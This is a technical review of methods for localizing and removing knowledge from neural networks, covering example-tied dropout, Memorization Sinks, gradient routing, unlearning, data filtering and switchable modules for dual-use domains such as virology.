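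Dropout was meant to stop networks from fitting chance patterns in their training data. On handwritten digits, adding it to a network trained with weight decay lowered the test error from 1.62% to 1.25%. Srivastava and colleagues think this is mainly because dropout reduces co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a unit can learn to correct another unit's mistakes instead of computing something useful by itself. An earlier paper, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), describes a co-adapted unit as one that helps only when several specific other units are present, and under dropout those units are often missing.

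In a linear model, the effect has an exact form. If two units contribute c1 and c2 to the prediction whenever they are on, the average squared error is

(target − p·(c1 + c2))² + p(1 − p)·(c1² + c2²)

With a target of 3 and p = 0.5, two units give the right average if they contribute 3 and 3, or 20 and −14. But the penalty p(1 − p)·(c1² + c2²) is 4.5 for the first pair and 149 for the second. Dropout therefore favours moderate contributions from each unit over large contributions that mostly cancel out.

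Dropout doesn't put knowledge in any particular place, because its masks ignore what an example is about. With p = 0.5, every unit learns from about half of the virology texts and half of the recipes in each pass through the data. Dropout also doesn't prepare a network to lose one chosen region, because the network practically never trains with the whole region switched off. For a region of 64 units, the chance that a mask does this is one in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion.

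### Masks that belong to particular examples

Knowledge can collect in known units if the dropout mask depends on the example. Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), using image classifiers trained with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class. A network can reproduce those wrong labels only by memorising them. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some units in each layer always on and gives each image a small fixed set of other units that are on only when that image comes up. After training, they switch off all the image-specific units.

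| Accuracy before → after the removal | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

For the mislabelled images, accuracy means how often the network gives the wrong label it was trained on. A network with ordinary dropout and a similar share of active units still gave that label 99.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, so random masks hadn't prevented memorisation. With example-tied dropout, accuracy on new images rose slightly when the units were removed, so the rest of the network hadn't become dependent on them, at least for new images. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network got wrong after the removal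 were ambiguous or unusual, and it had probably memorised those too.

When Maini and colleagues enlarged the always-on part from 10% to 60% of the units, accuracy on correctly labelled photographs after the removal rose from 84.2% to 93.0%. But the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced also rose, from 2.9% to 4.9%.

### The objection to forcing knowledge into place

Gradient masks let the removable part contribute to every prediction. Ghosal and colleagues tested the consequences on a language model with 344 million parameters, trained on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once each and another 100 that appeared 128 times each. In this experiment, described at the start, the repeated stories trained only a reserved set of neurons, and deleting those neurons did more harm the longer the model had trained. The model was also clearly worse on new stories before any deletion,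 because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories.

That loss of signal was unusually large here. The 100 repeated stories make up 39% of the training data (12,800 of 32,800 sequences), whereas the labelled biology articles made up only 3.7% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment with SGTM. Ghosal and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the number of reserved neurons using the loss measured before the deletion, so the tuning did not favour models that could work without those neurons. Choosing them differently might have reduced the harm, but probably would not have eliminated it.

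Their theorem traces this harm to the error from which the general neurons learn, because the reserved neurons still influence it on ordinary text.

Suppose that a general weight a and a reserved weight b both act on an input of 1, so that the prediction is a + b. Training on a repeated text has brought b to 0.5, and training on ordinary text can't change it. The program then trains a on ordinary text with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The error is a + 0.5 − 2, so a moves towards 1.5, whereas without b it would move towards 2.

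| Steps on ordinary text | a, trained alongside b | a, trained without b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 1.99 | 0.50 |

If we delete *b* after 50 steps, the prediction is 1.49, even though repeated text never changed *a*. The difference grows until *a* has fully adjusted to *b*, then levels off.

The theorem covers a two-layer linear network in which only the upper layer learns. It compares the network after the deletion with one that never saw the repeated example, and proves that their outputs on an input x differ by at least

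N · γ · (1 − γ)^N · c² · (length of x)

where N is the number of steps since the reserved weights last changed, γ is the learning rate, and c is the smallest overlap between any two inputs. The proof needs c to be positive, which means that the reserved weights respond at least a little to ordinary text. The main text of the paper simplifies the bound to a constant times N, but the full expression rises only until about 1/γ steps and then falls towards zero. The theorem therefore proves that deletion doesn't restore the network that never saw the example. The evidence that the harm keeps growing in a real language model comes from the measured losses.

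### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues concluded that the mask should also act on the prediction. In their method, Memorization Sinks, 70% of the neurons in each MLP are shared and run on every text. The other 30% form a pool of "sinks". The program uses each text's identifier to choose a fixed random subset of the pool, about 30% of it in the main experiments. That subset runs alongside the shared neurons every time the text appears. In an MLP with 4,096 hidden neurons, each text uses about 2,870 shared neurons and 370 of the 1,230 sinks. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

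Every text gets an identifier, and copies of the same text get the same one, so nobody has to mark which texts are repeated. In the larger experiments, the program computed the identifier from the document's tokens. An exact copy therefore gets the same sinks as the original, but a copy with one changed word would normally get different ones.

With this method, the shared neurons also learn from the repeated texts, which they don't do under the gradient mask. They could therefore memorise those texts, and the method relies on training on other texts to erase what they memorise. All texts reinforce what they have in common, such as grammar. A detail that occurs in only one text fades from the shared neurons, because training on other texts makes other words more likely in similar places. The sinks assigned to that text also learn the detail, but about 70% of the other texts don't use any given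 sink, so they can't change what it has learned.

Suppose each reading of a text adds 1 to the score of a memorised word, both in the shared neurons and in the text's sinks. Between two readings, the model reads 40 other texts, each of which takes 0.02 away from the neurons it uses. The shared neurons lose 0.8 in that time, while the sinks lose only 0.24 on average because fewer of the texts use them. After ten rounds, the shared neurons have a score of 2 and the sinks a score of 7.6. Once the sinks predict the word well, the error on it is small, so the shared neurons also get little signal to relearn it.

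Two experiments provide some direct evidence of this interference. Ghosal and colleagues showed a model the same story every 40 steps. In ordinary training, the loss on that story repeatedly fell as the model learned it and rose as the model forgot it. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower. Maini and colleagues found that the gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled images pointed in strongly opposed directions for most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels. A repeated story conflicts much less with other stories than a wrong label does with right ones, so training on other stories is likely to erase it from the shared neurons more slowly.

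On the children's stories, the model without its sinks did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model, and better than one that never saw the repeated stories, so the shared neurons had learned something general from them. The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. In the model with sinks, deleting the pool raised the loss on those stories to about 66% of that of a model that hadn't memorised them, so the shared neurons had evidently kept a good deal of the memorised text.

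The larger models had 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. An ordinary model had a far lower loss on the repeated stories than on new ones. Memorization Sinks closed at least half of that gap at both sizes, while the loss on new stories stayed close to the ordinary model's. Ghosal and colleagues left for future work the question of whether an attacker could extract the text that remained.

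The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it isolated the memorised text much less well at 50%. A copy with the wrong identifier runs on the wrong sinks, so the sinks that already hold the text can't reduce the error on it. The shared neurons then get a strong signal to memorise it again. Labelled experts failed to absorb unlabelled forest stories for the same reason.

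About 30% of the pool is active for every text, so the shared neurons could still come to rely on the pool's average output, even though they can't rely on any single sink. Ordinary dropout preserves the average after training by rescaling the weights, but deleting the pool removes it. Ghosal and colleagues don't describe any training with the whole pool switched off. Their results on new stories suggest that the dependence was small, though they tuned the settings for these results by the loss after deletion, which gave the method an advantage over their gradient masks.

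### Removing one source at a time

Deleting the pool removes the memorised details of every text at once, so it doesn't suit a publisher who wants only one article withdrawn. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (June 2026) proposed giving each source a fixed set of sinks and switching off only the sinks of the source to be removed. A source can be a single article, a publisher or a cluster of related documents.

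They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. About 75,000 articles therefore shared each sink, but two articles had only 1.25 sinks in common on average.

To test removal, the researchers turned facts from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, and counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. Switching off an article's sinks barely affected facts that also appeared in other articles. For facts found only in that article, the ratio mostly fell to near zero. Some of these facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could predict them too, presumably by inference from related articles. Two unlearning methods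 applied after ordinary training damaged the shared facts about as fast as the facts they were meant to remove.

A second experiment used web text sorted into 5,000 clusters by meaning, with the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched one trained on the web text alone, in its loss on the books and its performance on questions about them. Prompts that the researchers had optimised to extract passages worked no better on it than on that model. When retrained on part of the books, it relearned them about as slowly as the model that had never seen them. By contrast, NPO, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make the unwanted text less likely, lost its effect within ten steps.

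The sinks didn't noticeably reduce general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. Giving each source more sinks let the model learn more from it. In runs on a quarter of Wikipedia, the average ratio for facts from single articles rose from about 1 with 50 sinks per article to 5.8 with 250. Removal worked about equally well across that range.

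These results are weaker evidence about the third premise than they seem. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off a source's sinks, they switched on those of the most similar other source, so the 500 shared neurons always ran with 100 sinks, as in training. That is a reasonable way to serve a model after removing one article, but it doesn't show how the shared neurons would perform alone if a developer deleted the pool.

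Switching sinks off also isn't enough for a model with downloadable weights. The program computes the mask from the source's identifier, so a user who had the weights and the program could switch the sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting those neurons to zero permanently, but they report results only for switching. Permanently deleting one article's sinks would remove about one of another article's 100 sinks, and deleting the sinks of 80 randomly chosen articles would remove about 63% of the pool.

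The choice of what counts as one source matters even more for dangerous knowledge. If every virology paper is a separate source, a fact that appears in 50 of them is shared, and removing one paper leaves the fact in place. To remove the fact, the developer would have to treat the whole topic as one source, like the Harry Potter books, and would again depend on good labels. A virology paper in the wrong cluster would use that cluster's sinks and train the shared neurons.

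### The reply from gradient routing

In the virology experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which used gradient masks without forward masks, a short repair undid nearly all the damage that deleting the reserved neurons had done on ordinary text. This suggests that the rest of the network had come to depend heavily on those neurons, but that the dependence was quick to undo. A developer could accept that, as long as the repair doesn't also bring back the dangerous knowledge.

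Later methods try to prevent the dependence during training. SGTM switches off the removable region on a sample of harmless text. Roland and colleagues switch their removable modules on at random while the core of the model trains, but doing this too often harms both the core and what the model should retain.

Leaving b out of only a sample of steps can be enough, but the example with the two weights shows that it isn't when ordinary text can't change b. Suppose b is left out of one ordinary step in ten. Nine steps pull a towards 1.5 and the tenth pulls it towards 2, so a settles at about 1.55. The forward mask has then removed only a tenth of a's dependence on b.

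SGTM also lets unlabelled text train the region, and most of that text is harmless. In the example, b can then fall to 0 while a rises to 2, which is the only solution that gives the right prediction both with and without b. This is slow, taking about 140 steps to halve the remaining difference. In a real network, the region can learn to contribute little on harmless text and still respond to dangerous text, because the inputs differ. So the sample of forward-masked text probably works only because the region also learns from ordinary text. The gradient masks tested by Ghosal and colleagues didn't allow the region to do that.

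The Wikipedia results fit this account. SGTM's compute penalty of 5–6% on general knowledge reflects all the harm the method does to that knowledge, so any remaining dependence on the removable part must have been small. But Shilov and colleagues don't discuss co-adaptation, and they didn't train a version without the forward mask, so we don't know how much the mask contributed. They describe one of the weaker SGTM variants they tested as close to Memorization Sinks, but that variant had one region for the whole topic instead of separate sinks for each text, so the test doesn't settle which approach is better.

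The reply is weaker for neighbouring subjects. According to the theorem, dependence requires the reserved neurons to respond to text the model should keep, and the bound grows with the overlap. Medical articles probably activate a biology region much more than history articles do, and SGTM left the region on for nine-tenths of the medical articles. Some of the 38% shortfall in medicine, chemistry and earth science may therefore be knowledge that stopped working without the region, rather than biology that the deletion rightly removed. Briefly training the model further on medical text, with a separate check on biology, might help tell the two apart, since knowledge that only depended on the region should recover faster than knowledge that is missing.

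Even with forward masks, the general neurons learn nothing from the routed text, which was the other half of the objection. For dangerous knowledge, this is mostly intended. But the general neurons also miss whatever else those texts could have taught, a loss that should be small for a rare topic and much larger for a broad one such as biology.

The evidence so far suggests that forward masks answer the objection for general knowledge in a 254-million-parameter model. Leading models train on thousands of times more text, and the harm that Ghosal and colleagues measured grew with training. Researchers still need to do a long training run, with and without the forward mask, deleting the region from copies of the model at regular intervals and measuring the damage to neighbouring subjects.

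## Entanglement: when harmful and useful knowledge share the same machinery

The fourth premise is that dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. Training the rest of a model not to depend on a removable region doesn't help if that region holds something the rest needs. Suppose a developer wants a model with knowledge of general biology but not of how to make a particular virus more dangerous. The two subjects may share parameters or representations, and the model may be able to infer the dangerous part from what it keeps.

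### Parameters, representations and inference

In ordinary training, texts on both subjects update the same weights. Suppose an unlearning method takes a small step of size η that raises the loss on the hazardous topic. If g_f is the gradient of that loss and g_r is the gradient of the loss on general biology, then

rise in hazardous-topic loss ≈ η · (g_f · g_f)

rise in general-biology loss ≈ η · (g_f · g_r)

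With two weights, g_f = (1, 2), g_r = (2, 1) and η = 0.1, the forget and retain losses rise by 0.5 and 0.4. If the method changes only the second weight, they rise by 0.4 and 0.2, so there is less damage per unit of forgetting. If the loss on general biology didn't depend on that weight, there would be no damage. Training can change how much the subjects depend on the same weights, and gradient masks do so directly.

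Separate weights can still use the same representation. The units used to explain vaccines and the units that store hazardous facts may both depend on the model's representation of how viruses infect cells. Suppose the model represents each subject as a vector of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is c. Removing the hazardous direction shortens the vaccine vector to √(1 − c²), which is 0.98 if c is 0.2 and 0.6 if c is 0.8.

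Training can lower c, but probably not to zero when both subjects use the same concepts. In the digit experiment by Cloud and colleagues, an encoder trained without the digits 0–4 still encoded them well, presumably because all digits share strokes. Some concepts are much more entangled than others. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimated entanglement coefficients of 0.77 to 0.89 for horses, dogs, cats and bears in an image generator, but 0.27 for castles. Its theorem predicts a trade-off between removing a concept robustly and keeping the rest, whose severity depends on this coefficient.

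Inference is a different kind of obstacle because it doesn't depend on where the model stores knowledge. A model that keeps "p implies q" and "q implies r" can derive "p implies r" even after the developer deletes every parameter that held the conclusion. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes this pattern in its benchmark for removal under multi-step reasoning. A model that knows general biology well might work out some of the hazardous topic, and a user could supply the rest in the prompt. Data filtering has the same limit, so inference is no reason to prefer it to gradient routing.

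### Less entangled models suffer less damage

Earlier research on entanglement mostly compared different data or different unlearning methods on the same model. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed and varied the model. They used SGTM, which confines updates from labelled text to a small region, only to change how the model represents biology. They trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and ordinary training before that.

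To measure disentanglement, they averaged the final layer's activations over each test text, which turned every text into a point. They then compared the cloud of biology points with the clouds for other subjects in three ways:

- the Variance Entanglement Score, which compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them
- the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation
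- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points would have to move to turn one cloud into the other

On all three measures, more SGTM separated biology further from the other subjects. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fall into two groups rather than spreading out evenly.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU corrupts the activations on biology texts. The comparison below shows how many times more the other losses rose in the model without SGTM than in the most disentangled models, measured when each model's biology loss had risen by 0.4.

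| Unlearning method | Retained subjects, such as history and culture | Neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| WDR | about 1.3 times, with overlapping error bars | same direction, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so the fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% SGTM also did about as well under RMU as the disentangled group.

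The data and unlearning methods were the same, so the difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that something about SGTM training makes later unlearning less damaging, and a difference in entanglement is the most natural explanation. But SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a small region, so the study can't fully separate the effects of entanglement and localization. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models too.

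The models probably also started with different amounts of biology to forget. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the complete SGTM model was already poor at biology before the deletion. A rise of 0.4 from a high starting loss may not reflect as much lost knowledge as the same rise from a low one. Each share of SGTM also had only one model, since the five random seeds repeated the unlearning but not the training. A useful control would apply SGTM to randomly selected articles, which would disturb training about as much without isolating biology.

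*Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) reports a similar result from a different change to the model. Some networks fit their training data early but become good at new data only much later, which is known as grokking. The study applied the same unlearning methods to networks before and after grokking. With one method on a small image classifier, unlearning left accuracy on the images to be forgotten at 3.7% in the grokked network, compared with 25.1% in the network before grokking, and the grokked network was also more accurate on new images. The gradients from the forget set and the retain set were also less aligned after grokking. However, the grokked networks had trained five to six times as long and were more accurate before unlearning.

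Neither study, nor any other experiment of this kind, has tried to separate hazardous virology from harmless virology, which is the separation that matters most for safety. Wybitul and colleagues treated all of biology as the forget set, and most of what they wanted to keep was as remote from biology as history or geography. Medicine, chemistry and earth science separated from biology only about two-thirds as much as the remote subjects did, and harmless virology is even closer to hazardous virology than those three fields are to biology.

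### Finding the knowledge after ordinary training

SGTM has to be part of training, but developers already have many models trained without it. They would prefer to find where a finished model stores the dangerous knowledge and change only those parameters. Several unlearning methods work this way.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) tested three localization methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models had learned facts about invented authors, and each method selected the 10% of MLP output vectors that seemed most relevant to the facts to be removed. Changing a random 10% instead gave a better balance between forgetting and retention.

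This could mean that the methods targeted the wrong parameters, so Lee and colleagues built a case in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the retain set, then let the forget set update only a randomly chosen 10% of the vectors. They then ran each of four unlearning methods twice, once on those vectors and once on an equally large random set of other vectors. The results did not differ significantly for any method on either model (all p > 0.3).

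The two-unit network from the beginning suggests an explanation. Each unit contributes 1 to the prediction, so reducing unit 1's contribution to zero changes the output as much as deleting unit 2. An unlearning method that uses only outputs can therefore offset the knowledge elsewhere in the network and leave the original weights intact. The output would be the same as if the knowledge had been removed, but the knowledge might return more easily.

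Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested in *LACUNA* whether unlearning methods change the weights that store the information to be removed. They took 1,200 profiles, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing dataset of fictional people and split them into six groups. They then continued training two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on these details mixed with ordinary text. Gradient masks let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise enough of the details for the test.

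Three of the groups formed the forget set. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how strongly its change suggested that the method had targeted it. Localization precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget set's region scores higher than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose a location before editing, had a precision of 0.50, and SimNPO, which can change any weight, had 0.51 to 0.52. An "oracle" method that was given the correct region and applied a simple unlearning objective there reached about 0.91.

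The oracle also damaged the larger model less than SimNPO did. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points with the oracle and by 25 to 31 with SimNPO. To see whether the details would resurface, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each person in the forget set. The oracle leaked email addresses for the fewest people. SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

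These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. *LACUNA* compares an oracle with other unlearning methods, but it doesn't run the oracle's method on a random region of the same size, so the oracle's advantage could come partly from its objective or from changing fewer weights. Lee and colleagues ran that control, but they measured forgetting by the models' outputs, not by how easily the models relearned the facts. An experiment with both the control and a relearning test would show whether targeting the right location makes removal more durable.

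There is some evidence that the location of an edit affects how much knowledge a model can relearn. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three models' knowledge of which sport certain athletes play. One set of edits targeted components that strongly affect the final answer, and another targeted the MLP layers that first add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge returned with the first approach, but only about 20% with the second. The components with the strongest effect on the answer may only express a fact that the model retrieves elsewhere. This result comes from one small task, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn.

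*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found single parameter vectors that encode concrete concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that facts, including those in a hazardous-biology benchmark, tend to stay in the same MLP parameters during further training. The components behind skills such as copying a pattern move. It may therefore be possible to locate individual facts in a finished model, but locating a whole topic is harder.

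Even a correct location may not be the best place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a score that identified with near-perfect accuracy (0.98, where 0.5 is chance) where a model stored synthetic facts. But the storage site was the better place to apply unlearning for only 17 of 36 facts, about the rate expected by chance. Changing an added LoRA adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36. Qian and colleagues scored each result as forgetting minus damage to other abilities, and they left testing the forgetting against stronger attacks to future work.

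### Separating texts without labels

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that it may be better to confine sensitive knowledge during training than to look for it later. Confining it normally requires labels, but *Learn to be Unlearned* clusters the training texts by meaning instead. A small router then chooses which block of parameters gets the main gradient update for each cluster. All blocks still take part in every prediction. To remove a text later, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method only to the block chosen for its cluster.

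On two standard unlearning benchmarks, this method preserved more of the models' general performance than existing methods did, but forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same. The developer has to set up the clusters and blocks before training, so they can't apply the method to an existing model. Since every block contributes to every prediction, the other blocks can also come to depend on the one that the developer later changes.

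Clustering by meaning reduces the number of parameters shared by subjects that are easy to tell apart. It may do little to isolate a hazardous topic within biology, because harmless and hazardous virology papers use the same vocabulary and would probably end up in the same cluster. The developer would still have to separate the two within a single block.

### Working the knowledge out again

Even if harmful knowledge could be perfectly separated and removed, a model might work it out again from what it still knows. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with harmless knowledge in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They took 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and made models unlearn them one at a time. The models then had to solve programming problems that required the missing algorithm, with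 time limits that ruled out slower solutions. They could run code and got feedback on failed attempts. The table shows how many of the 20 algorithms each model recovered at least once in 128 trials.

| Model after unlearning | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Without hints, at least one model recovered each of 11 algorithms, and none recovered the other nine. All 11 were among the 12 algorithms with the easiest ratings, and no model recovered any of the six with the hardest. When the prompt included a step-by-step explanation, both thinking models solved every problem at least once, and removing stored knowledge could not have prevented this.

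The results without hints are harder to interpret. The unlearning method rewarded answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, so it may have suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it, and some of the recoveries could be recall rather than reasoning. In a separate test without unlearning, Zhao and colleagues only stopped the models from writing the algorithms' names, and the recovery rate fell by 23 percentage points on average. A model can therefore fail to recover an algorithm because it lacks a cue, even though it still has the knowledge.

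The models in the unlearning test were also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and stronger reasoners would probably recover more of the removed knowledge. Biology is harder to work out by reasoning alone than algorithms are, because many facts about viruses come from experiments and a model can't test its guesses by running code. But a model with access to published papers could look up those facts instead of guessing.

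A developer could make the hazardous topic harder to reconstruct by also removing the knowledge a model might infer it from. That knowledge is mostly ordinary biology and neighbouring subjects. The strict filter in the Wikipedia experiment removed both, which greatly weakened the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science.

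## Switchable modules for dual-use knowledge

The fifth premise is that the method works on realistic models. Realism depends partly on size and partly on what developers need. Virology is dual-use knowledge because it can help a user design a vaccine or a weapon. A vaccine laboratory needs a model with that knowledge, but the general public doesn't. A security company may need a model that knows about cyberattacks but not about viruses. The aim is therefore to produce a suitable model for each of them from a single training run.

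### What filtering achieves and what it costs

The baseline is a separate model for each group of users, trained on data without the unwanted subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that such filtering works in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous biology. Their strong filter, the imprecise one mentioned at the start, drops every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A milder version drops a flagged document only if a small classifier also scores it as hazardous.

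On a test of hazardous biology in which the models rated each question's four possible answers separately, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the strongly filtered one got 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. When the models saw all four answers together, the drop was smaller, from 43.0% to 35.4%. The average on four general tests hardly changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers over 10,000 steps and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. They don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, but they expect an attacker to have trouble finding good training text, since the benchmark and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to put together.

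Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computation for training. Training a separate model for each combination of domains takes much more. Four dual-use domains have 16 possible combinations, so a developer who wanted all of them would have to train 16 models.

### One core and several modules

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) as a way to get all the combinations from one run. GRAM starts from an ordinary transformer and adds several small MLPs, called modules, beside the main MLP in every layer. Each module belongs to one dual-use domain. The layer adds up the outputs:

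output = core MLP(x) + m1 · module1(x) + … + mN · moduleN(x)

Each m is a gate set to 0 or 1. During training, the label on a batch of text sets the gates and determines which parameters change, so there is no learned router. The "core" includes the main MLPs, attention layers, embeddings and everything else that all text shares.

| Batch | Active in the prediction | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | Everything active |
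| Virology text | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core sometimes |
| Unlabelled text | Core and all modules | Everything |

After training, the developer keeps the core and the modules that a user is allowed to have, and switches off or deletes the rest.

Two probabilities define "sometimes". Auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of domain text also updates the core. Raising it lets the core learn more of what is generally useful in virology papers, but also more virology. Core robustness is the probability that a random module also runs on general text. If modules never ran on general text during training, their output there could disrupt the core's predictions.

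In the main experiment on real data, auxiliary spread was 0.5 and core robustness was 0.2. The virology module therefore learned from every virology batch, and the core learned from about half. About 80% of general-text batches ran on the core alone.

The program drew virology batches at three times their share of the data, so the core updated on virology about 1.5 times as often as an ordinary model would. GRAM's isolation therefore can't come mainly from keeping virology away from the core. More likely, the virology module takes part in every prediction during those updates and reduces the error, which leaves the core less to learn.

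### Compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues convert them into training time. Their reference is a baseline model, an ordinary transformer trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps the baseline needs to reach the same loss / steps in the baseline's whole run

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its virology loss is 2.63 at step 6,000 and 2.50 at the end. A model with a virology loss of 2.63 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. Developers want a ratio near 1 on subjects they keep and a low ratio on subjects they remove. Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the baseline's losses and extend it, so a model that does better than the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

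Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a low ratio can correspond to a small difference in loss. In the example, a ratio of 0.6 means a loss only 5% higher. The computation shortfall in the SGTM Wikipedia experiment is roughly one minus this ratio, so the 99% shortfall on biology corresponds to a ratio of about 0.01.

### Switching off story topics

The first experiment used 2 million children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, their own modules and treated the other 44 as general text. The model had 26 million parameters. Its core MLP had 1,856 hidden units and each module had 192, so the core and one module together were as wide as the baseline's MLP.

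The comparison included filtering and two other baselines, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA here means training a core on general text alone, freezing it, and then training a separate adapter for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on the text to be forgotten. For the last column below, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

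| Compute ratio | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was close to filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. Relearning raised the ratio by 0.09 for both methods, so there is no sign that GRAM had merely hidden more knowledge than filtering leaves behind. MaxEnt's ratio rose by 0.14 and almost reached the baseline. LoRA removed the most but was also worst on general stories, partly because the adapters used up some of the training budget. (DEMix, with no shared core MLP, scored only 0.25 on general stories.)

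Sample stories show the effect on content. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house, GRAM with the alien module added a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it had the boy see tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model also produced a robot, which jumped out of a dancing broomstick. All three continuations were fluent, unlike the samples from the early experiments with gradient routing.

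Roland and colleagues used the same stories to vary the two probabilities. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved every score that should be high and worsened every score that should be low:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With core robustness at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories when run alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. At settings between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 either way. At 1, the core never ran alone during training, and its score without modules fell to 0.79. It had come to depend on having some module present, which is direct evidence for the main worry about the third premise. The scores between 0.4 and 0.8 show that moderate settings can largely prevent this.

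The number of topics mattered less. With up to 20 topics in separate modules, the ratio stayed around 0.88 for general stories and around 0.9 for kept topics. Removal got slightly worse, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and realistic data. The general data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Each of four domains added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Three of the domains were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general data included scientific papers so that a module couldn't gain an advantage just by learning how such papers look.

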